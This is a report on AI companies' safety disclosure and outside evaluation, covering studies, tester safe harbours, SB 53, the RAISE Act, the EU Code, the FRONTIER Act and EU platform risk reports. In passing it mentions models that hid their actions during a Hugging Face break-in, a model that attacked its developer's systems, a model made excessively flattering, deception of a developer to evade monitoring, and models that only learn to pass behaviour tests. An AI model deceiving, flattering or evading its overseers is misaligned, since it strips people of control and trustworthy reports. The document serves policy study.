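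They acknowledge that some secrecy is legitimate, but argue that it leaves many of the gaps unexplained. They draw on published research and their own experience, and don't give a rate. Some companies have since improved their practices. For example, OpenAI's system card for Astra named its outside testers.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 published system cards to whoever carried them out, and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, and the same few organisations appeared in different developers' reports. Developers funded some of these outsiders. The figures cover only evaluations that companies chose to mention and funding that somebody had disclosed, so they can't show how much outside testing took place.

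### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A company can welcome outside testers and still ignore them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public signs that companies had responded to outside testing.

Researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks.

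For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they identified no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

The 86% would include cases where a company fixed a flaw without saying so, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. Some companies may also have had good reasons to reject a finding. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release testing by the British and American governments found problems that developers then fixed, which suggests that some of the most useful exchanges happen in private.

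If a company fixes a problem without announcing it, outsiders can't tell that it did. A prospective buyer who reads that a model gives dangerous answers usually can't find out whether the company did anything about it. Companies could easily solve this by publishing a list of outside findings with a short reply to each, much as software makers publish lists of the security flaws they have fixed.

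Casper and colleagues found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### The researchers' own ties

The people who study AI companies often have connections to them. Technology companies fund academic AI research, and universities depend on them for computing power and jobs for their graduates. Stanford HAI's workshop report, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, describes OpenAI's collaboration on a set of model tests with the Stanford research centre that publishes the Transparency Index. One of the Index's authors joined Google, which the Index scores.

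Neither tie shows that anyone altered a score, and OpenAI's score was below average. The Index's yes-or-no questions also limit how much a biased scorer could skew the results, because anyone who suspects that Google got an undeserved point can check it.

The small size of the field is a less obvious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors. They include Anka Reuel, who led the Evaluation Cards audit of test settings, Malcolm Murray, who helped to score safety frameworks at SaferAI, and Casper, who led the Belfer study. Others work at METR and Apollo, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits the paper recommends. These people know the subject well, and according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim. But when several of these studies agree that companies need more outside scrutiny, readers shouldn't treat their conclusions as wholly independent.

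Evaluators and company staff also tend to know each other and to think alike about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, that this could produce a "monoculture". Evaluators who share a company's assumptions may overlook the same things it does, even when they have no financial reason to. Kalkar and colleagues themselves think evaluators focus too much on catastrophes and too little on everyday harms. Several members of their group work for evaluation organisations, so they are describing a market they might serve.

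The mapping of system cards traced the funding for outside evaluations to a similarly small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A foundation has no product to protect, but it can still influence which risks get studied by deciding which proposals to fund. Disclosure helps more with money and jobs, which evaluators can easily list, than with shared beliefs. The best remedy for shared beliefs is probably to have people with different views run the tests.

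### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testers who work without a company's invitation face other risks. To find out whether a company catches people who misuse its product, a tester has to behave like one of them, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the tester's account and may threaten to sue. GAO's investigators had a federal agency behind them and could continue after a platform suspended an account, but a graduate student who lost access halfway through a project might have to abandon it.

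Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect people from penalties if they test in good faith and follow accepted practice. A company can offer one in its terms of use, and lawmakers can create one that applies to every company.

Testing with a company's permission is sometimes a poor substitute for testing unannounced. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers can treat them differently, on purpose or by accident, and the test then reveals little about how the company would treat a real attacker. For example, an attacker might split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send each from a different account. A tester can only find out whether the company would notice by trying this unannounced.

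If testers had blanket immunity, a criminal could claim to be a researcher to avoid liability. A careless tester could also cause real harm by publishing a jailbreak that still works, and the victims would have no one to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to be narrow and to depend on the tester's conduct. Reasonable conditions might be that testers tell the company first, give it time to fix the problem, and take no more of other people's data than they need to prove their point.

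Software companies have long worked with rules like these. Many invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay them for what they find, and they have learned to tell a researcher who reports a flaw from an attacker who exploits it. AI companies may find this harder, because they can't tell a tester who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb from someone who wants to build one until the tester sends in a report.

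## What disclosure laws and pledges require

Most outside checks on AI companies depend on the companies' consent, but California has required some disclosure since January 2026. The European Union has its own rules, and New York's will start in January 2027. Many companies have also signed voluntary pledges. These laws and pledges differ widely in what they require, though people tend to call them all "transparency rules" or "safety laws".

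### Four duties

A duty to publish requires a company to put information where anyone can read it. A duty to file requires it to send the information to a regulator, which can act on it but normally keeps it confidential, so the public learns little. A duty to submit to an audit requires it to let outsiders examine its records and models, question its staff and reach their own conclusion.

Unlike a disclosure requirement, a safety standard sets how safe a company's models or practices must be. A company could publish, file and be honest with its auditors about a model that is too dangerous to release, and only a safety standard would stop the release.

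Several of these rules require more than disclosure but don't set a safety standard. The company must write its own safety framework and then follow it. A regulator can enforce that requirement, but the company decides how strict the framework is, so a violation is hard to establish when the framework promises very little.

| | Who it covers | Publish | File | Audit | Safety standard | Largest penalty |
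|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | The company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Two tiers, much like California's | Yes | Yes | No | The company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks | Summaries, when needed | Yes | Outside tests, with exceptions | The company's own risk limits | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
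| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Three tiers, set by computing power, revenue and spending | Yes | Yes | Yearly, for large developers | An outside verdict, for the very largest | $1 million per day for most violations |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Yes | No | No | The company's own risk limits | None |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The Act sets no minimum for any of them, so a company that does very little outside assessment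 could apparently meet that requirement by saying so.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The summary can appear in a system card. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Act therefore does not cover tests for bias or for advice that harms one user at a time.

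If this duty had applied in 2025 and the models had passed the computing threshold, xAI could not lawfully have waited six weeks to publish results for Grok 4. Google, which defended itself by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, would have had to rely on an exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. That exception hardly fits a release to the general public.

The company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

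Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models' attempts to hide what they had done met a separate test. Under that test, a model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

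Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. The maximum for one violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so bad publicity would probably hurt the company more.

The first well-known complaint came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the High level for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods.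 It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading may be right. But the dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow rules they wrote themselves, because a company that wrote an unclear promise can explain on the day of release what the promise meant. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

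### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set a full safety standard that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, without the ban on risky releases.

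Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, report safety incidents and file disclosures with the state. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, though that should include any popular chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

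Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law will give a new state office the power to make rules, so officials may be able to ask companies for more detail without going back to the legislature.

According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by early June 2026, and the bill differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent third-party audits.

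### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the company still has to comply with the Act by other means.

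Signatories send most of their information to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. They must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. For each new model, they also send a report on how they ran and scored their tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model compared with people. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This is far more than California requires, and much closer to the level of detail in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

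The public sees less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Act did not let the Commission fine companies for breaking them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

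### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Federal politicians have been trying to limit state AI laws while they work out a national one. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's law stayed in force.

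In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years. It would also have required disclosures and audits, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

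Obernolte and Trahan replaced it in July with a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer, all of which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations:

- **Frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.
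- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development in the past three years, would also publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements. Each year they would hire an auditor to check whether they had followed it.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a licensed verification organisation. It would report at least every six months on whether their protections were adequate.

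Large developers would publish the yearly audit report, with redactions. The auditor would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result.

The licensed organisations would judge whether a company's protections are good enough, which no American law now requires. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Many people would consider that far too risky. Two organisations could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they estimated its benefits differently.

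A company that failed this test would not automatically have to change anything. It would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets penalties for not hiring a verifier, refusing access or misreporting the findings, but not for ignoring the verifier's advice. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring some corrections. The Commerce Secretary could also order a suspension of a model's development, release or internal use if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

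The bill would also override state law on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, this time with no end date. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, interprets this as covering only new state laws, which would leave California's Act in force. But a company could argue that an existing state duty is "new" wherever it goes beyond the federal one, and a court would probably have to decide.

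Supporters want one set of rules to replace a patchwork of state ones, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues in its announcement of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state rules and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is hard to answer, because California's Act already protects safety staff who report violations and the June draft also banned retaliation.

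*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill. The company had already proposed in June that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI would accept audits that California doesn't require, but it would also gain a single set of rules and protection from stricter state laws.

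LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced on 23 July and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees did approve over the summer had reached a vote of the full House as of September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

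### The pledges

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set risk limits and publish a safety framework by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. As written, this is stricter than California's Act, which does not require such a promise. But each company sets its own limits, and nobody can penalise it for exceeding them. By December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

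An industry standards body could demand more of the companies if they create one. Rubio-Licht reported in mid-September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. That authority can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law makes most of them join. An AI body with voluntary membership would have no such power over a developer that disliked its results.

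Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find, and clear responsibility for doing so. The Seoul commitments include no such duty.

### Which gaps the rules would close

Current law does more to fill the gap in published test results than any other disclosure gap. A large developer that releases a frontier model in California now has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk at launch, and the law almost certainly covers the largest American companies. But the Act requires summaries only of assessments that the company's own framework calls for. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, outsiders may never know unless an employee reports it.

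The Act will do much less about the 813 Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure, because most were probably too small to be covered. Even DeepSeek's V3, a leading model when it came out in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. That estimate is the product of the 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time, 14.8 trillion units of training text, and the usual six calculations per parameter for each unit. Newer models are larger, but companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for training, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law applies. California has told its Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

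Of these instruments, the EU Code is the only one in force that calls for close to enough detail about testing methods, but that detail goes to the AI Office, so it doesn't help customers or academics who want to check a score. California's summaries can omit the number of attempts, the prompts and the grading. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a new assessment of a very large developer to reproduce earlier findings, but the public still could not repeat the tests.

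Evidence that safeguards work also goes mainly to regulators. Under the EU Code, reports to the AI Office cover safeguards. California requires a company to describe its approach to safeguards and to having outsiders assess them, but doesn't list safeguard tests among the results the company must publish. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to giving the public this evidence, though it would do little for customers of smaller developers. Verifiers would assess the protections of very large developers, including those on models they use internally, and the developers would have to publish the reports with redactions.

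None of these measures would fully close the fourth gap, unannounced changes to safety frameworks. California requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The EU's changelogs must explain how and why a framework changed, but companies send them to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. As Zhu points out, neither the EU nor California requires a company to identify every commitment it has changed. A company could therefore justify a revision without mentioning a commitment it had dropped.

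California's Act also doesn't define a material modification. xAI could argue that the numerical limit on dishonesty it dropped in June 2026 was not material to its framework as a whole. The FRONTIER Act defines the term as a "significant change", which would leave room for the same argument. Its yearly audit would check whether a company kept the promises in its framework, but not which promises it had deleted.

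California also does not require companies to keep old versions of their compliance frameworks online. Anthropic's framework, which it wrote to meet the law, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers therefore cannot check whether the changelog is accurate. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change, which would take little work because they already know what they edited.

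## Do the findings justify regulation?

It doesn't follow from the fact that AI companies publish too little about their safety tests that governments should make them publish more. Getting from the findings to a new legal duty takes an argument with five premises:

1. Outsiders need a company's test methods and results to judge its release decisions.
2. Companies publish too little for outsiders to do that.
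3. Companies will not publish enough voluntarily.
4. A legal duty would produce information that people can use.
5. The benefits of the duty would exceed its costs in security, expense and premature standards.

The independent studies are mostly relevant to the second premise. Someone could accept all their findings and still oppose a new law, for instance because they expect it to produce only paperwork.

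### Who needs the results

*We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the publication Transformer, gives two practical reasons why test results should reach people outside the company. If a company learns that its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know at once to prepare defences. Outside experts may also notice problems that a company's own testers miss. OpenAI's tests, for example, did not catch that an update had made GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, excessively flattering.

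Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing a product themselves, as GAO did with four chatbots, even without the company's results. But they can't judge a release until after it happens, and they can't see what the model would do without its safeguards.

It is harder to explain why the public should see the results. Airline passengers rely on a regulator with agreed standards, expert staff and the power to ground planes, rather than reading a wing's stress tests themselves. Perhaps AI companies should likewise report only to a few inspectors, but no American agency yet has all three for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify a technology's harms, partly because governments have limited resources. It therefore often favours public disclosure.

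Governor Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The California Report takes no position on any particular law, but its motto is "trust but verify", meaning companies should disclose what they know and outsiders should check it. Bommasani and several of its other writers also work on the Transparency Index, so the two projects' agreement about industry secrecy is not independent confirmation.

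At least some outsiders, then, need the methods and results. How much everyone else should see depends partly on how dangerous the details are.

### Whether companies publish too little

The case against most developers is straightforward. SemiAnalysis found matching safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases, and Wan and colleagues found that only one company in 13 had risk tests outsiders could repeat.

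These averages are weak evidence about the companies whose models are probably the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports that include bad results and name outside testers. If the main worry is the most capable models, it matters less that a smaller company published nothing about a minor one.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even the leading companies say too little about the risk of people losing control of AI. She finds their claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions. When a company reports a good score on a test of its model's behaviour, outsiders struggle to tell whether the model behaves well or has only learned to pass such tests. Researchers at rival companies read these reports for ideas about training and monitoring, but Cotra says the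 reports rarely give enough practical detail to be as useful as they could be.

This is one expert's judgment rather than a measurement, and Cotra's employer does the kind of investigation she recommends. But some evidence supports it. Astra's system card reports how often the model refused requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, but only a METR review from inside OpenAI revealed gaps in how the company monitored its own agents. For the leading developers, the second premise holds on some subjects but not others.

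### Whether they would publish enough without a law

The Transparency Index offers some evidence of what public pressure alone can achieve. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This is plausible, since few people would switch chatbots because a rival had disclosed more about its training data.

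Changes in the companies' scores since the first edition in 2023 fit this explanation. Amazon rose from 12 that year to 39 in 2025. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were the two most open at first and are now the least open. The questions changed between editions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Similar lawsuits and lawyers could also have pushed five large companies towards similar scores.

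Companies may also worry that openness attracts criticism. Stein-Perlman could criticise the biological tests of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in detail in 2025 because those companies had published them, and the Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on the company's own framework. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics much less to quote. But secrecy draws criticism too. Researchers at rival companies publicly attacked xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and the only companies with an overall F in the AI Safety Index were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which answered its survey. It is reasonable to suspect that open companies get more criticism than secretive ones, but nobody has measured whether they do.

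Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of other industries. In tobacco and oil, the companies that knew the most about a risk also had the most to lose by disclosing it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while their public statements emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company described such projections as speculative.

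The tobacco comparison shows why a company might keep quiet, but none of the independent studies has found an AI company hiding proof of a comparable harm. Hiscott (2025) also makes the comparison in *Smokescreen*, and acknowledges that some AI leaders openly discuss their products' dangers. She mentions a cynical interpretation, that they do so to present themselves as the only people who can solve the problem.

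The best reason to doubt the third premise is that companies have recently become more open. Google and xAI published reports on launch day in November 2025, DeepSeek has published a policy on serious risks, and MiniMax has admitted that its model attacked its systems. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. IBM scored 95 in the Transparency Index, although no law required most of what it disclosed.

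IBM's score shows that a company can be very open, but not that its competitors will choose to be. Companies can also stop disclosing what they once volunteered, as AI21 Labs did with its energy use, its carbon emissions and the computing power it used for training. Newsom had signed California's law two months before Google and xAI published those launch-day reports, so their improvement may not show what companies would do if no law were coming. Voluntary publication will probably keep growing, but there is little reason to expect it to cover the results that companies would most like to keep private.

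### What mandatory risk reports have produced in Europe

California's disclosure law is less than a year old, so the closest test of whether such laws work is the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Every year, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess their "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also reduce the risks, undergo an outside audit and publish reports. The first reports came out in November 2024.

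In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against mandatory disclosure laws in general. They said that lawmakers like these laws because they look cheap and attract little opposition, but that people seldom read what companies disclose, or understand it when they do. Passing such a law can also take the place of something more effective. Most of their examples were documents for ordinary consumers, such as mortgage forms and terms of use. The objection is weaker for AI companies' safety reports, which have expert readers, provided the reports contain something an expert can use.

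Experts who read the European reports were mostly disappointed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reviewed three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that each report ran to more than 100 pages, and that later ones were easier to read but hardly more informative. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most affected or how it reached that rating.

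Readers can't easily compare the ratings either. Watolla (2026) points out in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Google used no scale for the severity of a risk, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X five. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, published an overview of the first reports. In it, the Board listed companies' protective measures without judging how well they worked, and declined to assess whether any company had complied with the law.

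The reports also gave little evidence of whether those measures worked. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the campaign groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy examined what seven services had published about elections and public debate. They found long lists of measures but no baseline figures or measurable outcomes, so outsiders couldn't check any measure's effect. When companies did give figures, they sometimes drew conclusions that the figures didn't support. X said that users had appealed against about 2% of the labels it used to restrict the reach of posts and had won 1% of those appeals, and it concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. But appeals can't reveal mistakes in the roughly 98% of cases where nobody appealed.

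These reviewers all want more disclosure, so they may judge the platforms' reports harshly. Still, their complaints closely resemble those about AI companies' reports, even though the law required the platforms to publish.

A different part of the same law produced better information because it requires platforms to report specific numbers about how they moderate content. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its decisions and reversed the decision in 247,357 cases, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after some 3 million complaints, or 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures could be right, since people are more likely to appeal mistakes and some decisions may not have been automated. But ECNL could see the apparent conflict between the figures and ask for an explanation, which it couldn't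 do if TikTok had reported only a rating of "medium".

Clearer instructions also seem to help. The European Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies compared their own practices with them in their 2026 reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Audits can be critical, but they don't necessarily change what a company does. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting its reasons for refusing to check every user's age.

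Complying only on paper is riskier for a company when a regulator checks its documents against the facts. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service. Mystery shoppers working for the Commission found that a very high percentage of the chargers they selected failed basic safety tests. The case took 19 months from opening to fine, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

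Mandatory reports can also give a regulator evidence against the company that wrote them. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, a finding Meta can still contest. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Other companies may learn from the case to admit less, but Temu's fine discourages this by showing that a vague report can also be penalised.

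A legal duty therefore seems to work best when the law specifies the information companies must report and a regulator checks it. A duty to describe risks in general terms mostly produces long documents. Specific reporting may be harder for AI companies than for platforms, which can count their moderation decisions, because nobody can count the attacks a model might make possible. Even a good report doesn't prove safety, and Scott and Jahangir stress that the European reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

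An AI product will soon provide a more direct test. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It designated the first platforms in April 2023, and their reports came out 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear in early 2028.

### What disclosure would cost

Bommasani and colleagues address several objections to disclosure, including security, trade secrets, free speech and the burden on innovation. They reply that the AI industry is so immature that companies could disclose much more before sacrificing anything important. Companies can leave working attacks out of their reports and give sensitive commercial information only to the government. Companies also lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and they have already produced much of the information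 for their own use.

American courts may strike down laws that compel companies to publish information, on the grounds that they violate free speech. Bommasani and colleagues note that a requirement is more likely to survive if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A requirement to publish a test score would presumably be more likely to survive than one to give an opinion on the chance of a catastrophe.

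These replies are sensible, but they don't include an estimate of what compliance would cost. Even when a company has a result on file, publishing it takes more work, because lawyers have to check it and someone has to edit out dangerous details, all by launch day. Companies often write model reports under severe time pressure already, and new duties could take up the time of the staff who run the tests.

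The direct expense is probably small for the companies that current laws cover. An outside audit that reruns a sample of a company's tests might cost $1 million or more. For a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a much smaller share. A start-up would find an audit far harder to afford, which is a good reason to keep the thresholds.

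When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back AI development in Europe. Meta has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but companies do need to know what a rule means before they can follow it. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how easily people can disagree about a single sentence.

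Premature standards are a more serious problem. A law passed in early 2026 requiring every developer to report its ExploitBench score would already be of little use for comparing the best models, since Astra has scored 100%. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belt requirements as a safety rule that saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. But by the time the American government required seat belts in 1968, Volvo had been fitting the modern type for nine years, and anyone could check whether a car had them. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent safeguard would be for a model that might deceive its developer.

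Hiscott replies that process rules, such as a duty to document tests, burden companies much less than limits on what they may produce. A nutrition label, for example, restricts a food company less than a ban on an ingredient. She also argues against waiting for clear proof of harm, because the companies do much of the research and have become less open about their results. Her reasoning is persuasive as a defence of requiring companies to describe whatever tests they run, but much less so as a defence of requiring one particular test.

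### Public evidence or confidential audits

Cotra draws a different conclusion from the immaturity of the science. She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

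She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, who would find it harder to hide an incompetent or overly friendly investigation if they had to show their evidence.

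Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. In the long run, she wants technical standards shared across the whole industry and internationally, and she sees public evidence as the way to develop them.

Anthropic argues for sharing more of the evidence in confidence. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Confidential access can also uncover tests that the company left out of its public report.

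The two positions conflict less than they appear to. An auditor can already confirm that a company ran a particular test before release, because that is a question of fact. Cotra's argument is much stronger against an auditor who certifies that the risk of losing control of a model is low. Without an agreed method for assessing that risk, the verdict is an expert opinion, and readers need the evidence to judge how far to trust it.

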